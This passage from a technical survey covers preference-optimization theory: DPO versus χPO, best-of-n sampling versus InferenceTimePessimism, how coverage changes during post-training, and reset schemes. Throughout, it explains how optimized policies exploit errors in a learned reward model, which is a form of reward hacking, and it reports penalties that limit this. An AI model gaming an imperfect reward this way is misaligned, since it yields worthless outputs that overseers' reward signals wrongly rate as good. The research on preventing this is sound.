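The reference policy need not be good on average, but it must sometimes give the responses that the comparator gives. If it gives the best response to a prompt once in a million times, a comparator that always gives that response has a coefficient of a million. The best β also depends on C(c), which nobody knows in advance. A β proportional to 1/√n works for every comparator, but the bound then contains C(c) instead of its square root. As in the guarantees for RPO and PET, the bound also grows exponentially with the reward range R, through a factor e^(2R) that is about 22,000 when R is 5.

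The Bradley–Terry assumption rules out cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Without this assumption, a natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats in a majority of comparisons. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always come close to this goal if the data is only guaranteed to cover such a policy, no matter how much data there is.

They also prove that no value of β lets DPO match χPO's guarantee. Their simplest example has one prompt and four responses. The numbers below are for 1,000 comparisons.

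| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Reward in the other candidate function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

There is a 14% chance that responses 2 and 3 never appear in the data. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. If it does, DPO with β = 0.05 gives the worthless response 3 about 96% of the time. DPO also lowers the probability of response 1 from 50% to 4%, even though that response is common in the data and better than the others there. χPO with β = 0.03 gives response 3 less than 1% of the time and loses only 0.004 compared with always giving response 1.

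A larger β limits DPO's loss on this prompt to about 0.03. But a large β does badly on prompts where a common response is only slightly better than the alternatives, because it hardly lets the policy change. Huang and colleagues combine the two kinds of prompt and prove that DPO's worst-case loss is at least of order 1/log n for any β, compared with 1/√n for χPO. Starting from 1,000 comparisons, halving 1/√n takes a total of 4,000, while halving 1/log n takes a million. RPO also fails on this example. Its guarantee does not apply, because a class with two reward functions is not convex.

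Huang and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the table shows win rates averaged over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
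| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was much less sensitive to β and to long training. But each row compares penalties of different strengths, since χPO's penalty includes DPO's KL term and adds to it. At each method's best setting, the difference was well within the standard error, so the experiment does not show that χPO produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO.

### Why best-of-n sampling gets worse

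Best-of-n sampling has no explicit penalty, but n limits how far the policy moves. Choosing among n responses makes each response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the average reward error is at most ε√n. This limit loosens as n grows. In the example with the worthless response, best-of-n returns that response 1% of the time with n = 100, 10% with n = 1,000 and 63% with n = 10,000.

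Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the loss against a comparator c by two terms, up to constants:

R × C(c) log(R/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response, but the second rises, because the sample is also more likely to include a response that the reward model badly overrates. They prove that best-of-n cannot avoid this rise in the worst case, and that its loss can be of order ε^(2/3) even with the best n. The lower limit on the loss for all methods is of order ε√C(c). With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and C(c) = 4, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the best n is about 54 and gives a loss of about 0.07, while the lower limit is about 0.02.

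Best-of-n nearly reaches this limit when the comparator raises no response's probability by much more than the average ratio. Math problems with a single correct answer are an example. If the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time, a comparator that gives only that policy's correct solutions makes each ten times as likely, so the average and largest ratios are both 10.

### InferenceTimePessimism

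Huang, Block and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies a chi-squared penalty while choosing a response, without changing the model's weights. For each prompt, it does the following:

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Find the number λ for which the average of w(y) = max( 0, (r(y) − λ)/β ) over these responses is 1.
3. Draw more responses one at a time, accept each with probability w(y)β/(R − λ), and return the first one accepted.
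4. If none of n responses is accepted, return one more draw.

The weight w(y) says how many times as likely a response should be as under the reference policy. Suppose β is 0.1 and a single response among those scored has a reward of 1, while the rest have 0. If there are ten responses, its weight is 10 and it gets all the probability. If there are 100, its weight is 10.9 and its probability 11%, and if there are 10,000, its probability is 0.11%. Best-of-n would return it every time. (The method uses half the chi-squared divergence as its penalty, which is why the last figure is higher than the earlier 0.06%.)

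For any fixed β, once n is large enough, the loss is at most of order

ε√C(c) + βC(c) + ε²/β.

More samples cannot make this bound worse. With the best β, the bound matches the lower limit up to a constant. Huang and colleagues note that actual performance can still fall as n grows if it starts out better than the bound. The number of samples required is about R/β, up to a logarithmic factor. Using the same accept-or-reject method to imitate the best KL-penalized policy can take e^(R/β) samples. When R/β is 10, that is about 22,000 samples instead of 10.

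They tested both methods with several language models and reward models. On school math problems with a small reward model called OASST, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while InferenceTimePessimism's kept rising. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, with 8,192 samples per prompt. ARMO-RM is the largest of the four reward models.

| Language model and task | Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-n |
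|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, school math | OASST | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini, school math | ARMO-RM | +12.4 | +13.1 |
| Mistral-7B, school math | OASST | +4.2 | −12.1 |
| Mistral-7B, school math | ARMO-RM | +53.2 | +63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, advanced math | OASST | +10.3 | −20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, advanced math | ARMO-RM | +91.4 | +102.1 |

Pessimism improved results with the poor reward model but lost some of the gain from the good one. The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but kept n fixed for best-of-n. They report that the two methods perform similarly when n is well chosen. This fits their theory, since every task in the table has answers that are either right or wrong.

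### How coverage changes during post-training

A penalty cannot help a model find good responses that it never generates. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that best-of-n can succeed only if pretraining has given the model good coverage of the desired responses. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports similar evidence for reinforcement learning. One experiment rewarded a model only for producing a particular quotation. The unmodified Qwen3-8B base model never produced it during training, so the reward stayed at zero and the model learned nothing.

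Good coverage at the start can also disappear during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage by the expected number of samples needed to get an optimal response. For REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO, they construct a problem where this number starts at no more than 6 but grows exponentially during training, even though the average reward keeps rising. Training then needs exponentially many steps to recover. This happens even with correct rewards, exact gradients, and a KL penalty of any strength toward the base model.

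A single update can reduce coverage while raising the average reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6, another has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 1/2, and the remaining probability is spread over 1,000 worthless responses. REINFORCE changes each response's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. The second-best response's score therefore rises more than twice as much as the best response's, and the best response's probability falls slightly.

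A KL penalty toward a fixed base model does not solve this. The penalty must be weak for the policy to become nearly optimal, but a weak penalty lets the policy move far from the base model during training. Huang and colleagues instead use a strong penalty and repeatedly reset the reference policy to the latest model. Each round makes a small, safe change, and together the rounds can reach the optimum. For policies that are linear in fixed features, they prove that several training methods with such resets need only as many samples and steps as the base model's coverage dictates. These methods include simplified versions of PPO and of the methods used to train the Kimi models.

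These proofs assume that the reward is correct. With an imperfect reward model, resets can remove the protection the penalty was meant to provide. If each round reaches the KL optimum, ten rounds with β = 1 give the same policy as one round with β = 0.1. In the example, the probability of the worthless response rises from 0.03% after the first round to 69% after the tenth. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) also warn that repeated resets make a policy collapse onto the response with the highest learned reward. They recommend keeping the original reference policy or correcting the reward for the changes already made.

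### When a KL penalty is enough

New comparisons between the optimized policy's responses can correct the mistakes that a KL penalty allows. If the worthless response makes up 0.01% of the reference policy's output, about two of every 10,000 comparisons between that policy's responses will pair it with a different response. Once the optimized policy gives it 69% of the time, about 43 of every 100 new comparisons will.

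Kim and colleagues prove that DPO with its ordinary KL penalty can need far fewer comparisons if each round collects new ones between responses from the latest model. For linear policies, the number needed depends on the initial coverage coefficient C, a limit R on the size of the policy's parameters, and the permitted error ε in those parameters. Training only on responses from the original model can require on the order of C/ε² comparisons. With new comparisons in each round, the number is on the order of the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε). If C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 39,000 comparisons instead of a million, ignoring constants and other logarithms.

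The first round still needs enough comparisons to overcome the original model's poor coverage. Kim and colleagues remove this requirement by drawing half of each batch from a distribution designed to cover every feature direction, so that two rounds are enough. Their theory assumes that the annotator's choices reflect the true preferences. If another AI system makes the comparisons, the policy learns that system's preferences, including its mistakes. In their experiments, DPO with new comparisons did better than DPO with a fixed dataset and improved steadily from round to round.

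A KL penalty tuned against the true objective can also work well with a fixed reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model with PPO against a small reward model and treated a larger one as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each, a KL penalty reached 16.81 and a chi-squared penalty 16.94. This difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs, although the chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of coefficients.

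In tasks with many steps, the choice of what to penalize can matter more than the choice of divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a reward that put too much weight on cost. Penalizing changes in the doses did not help, because slightly smaller doses added up to dangerous glucose levels. The best policy trained this way had a return of −73,400, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600. Penalizing changes in how often the policy visited each combination of patient state and dose raised the return to −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or act over many turns.
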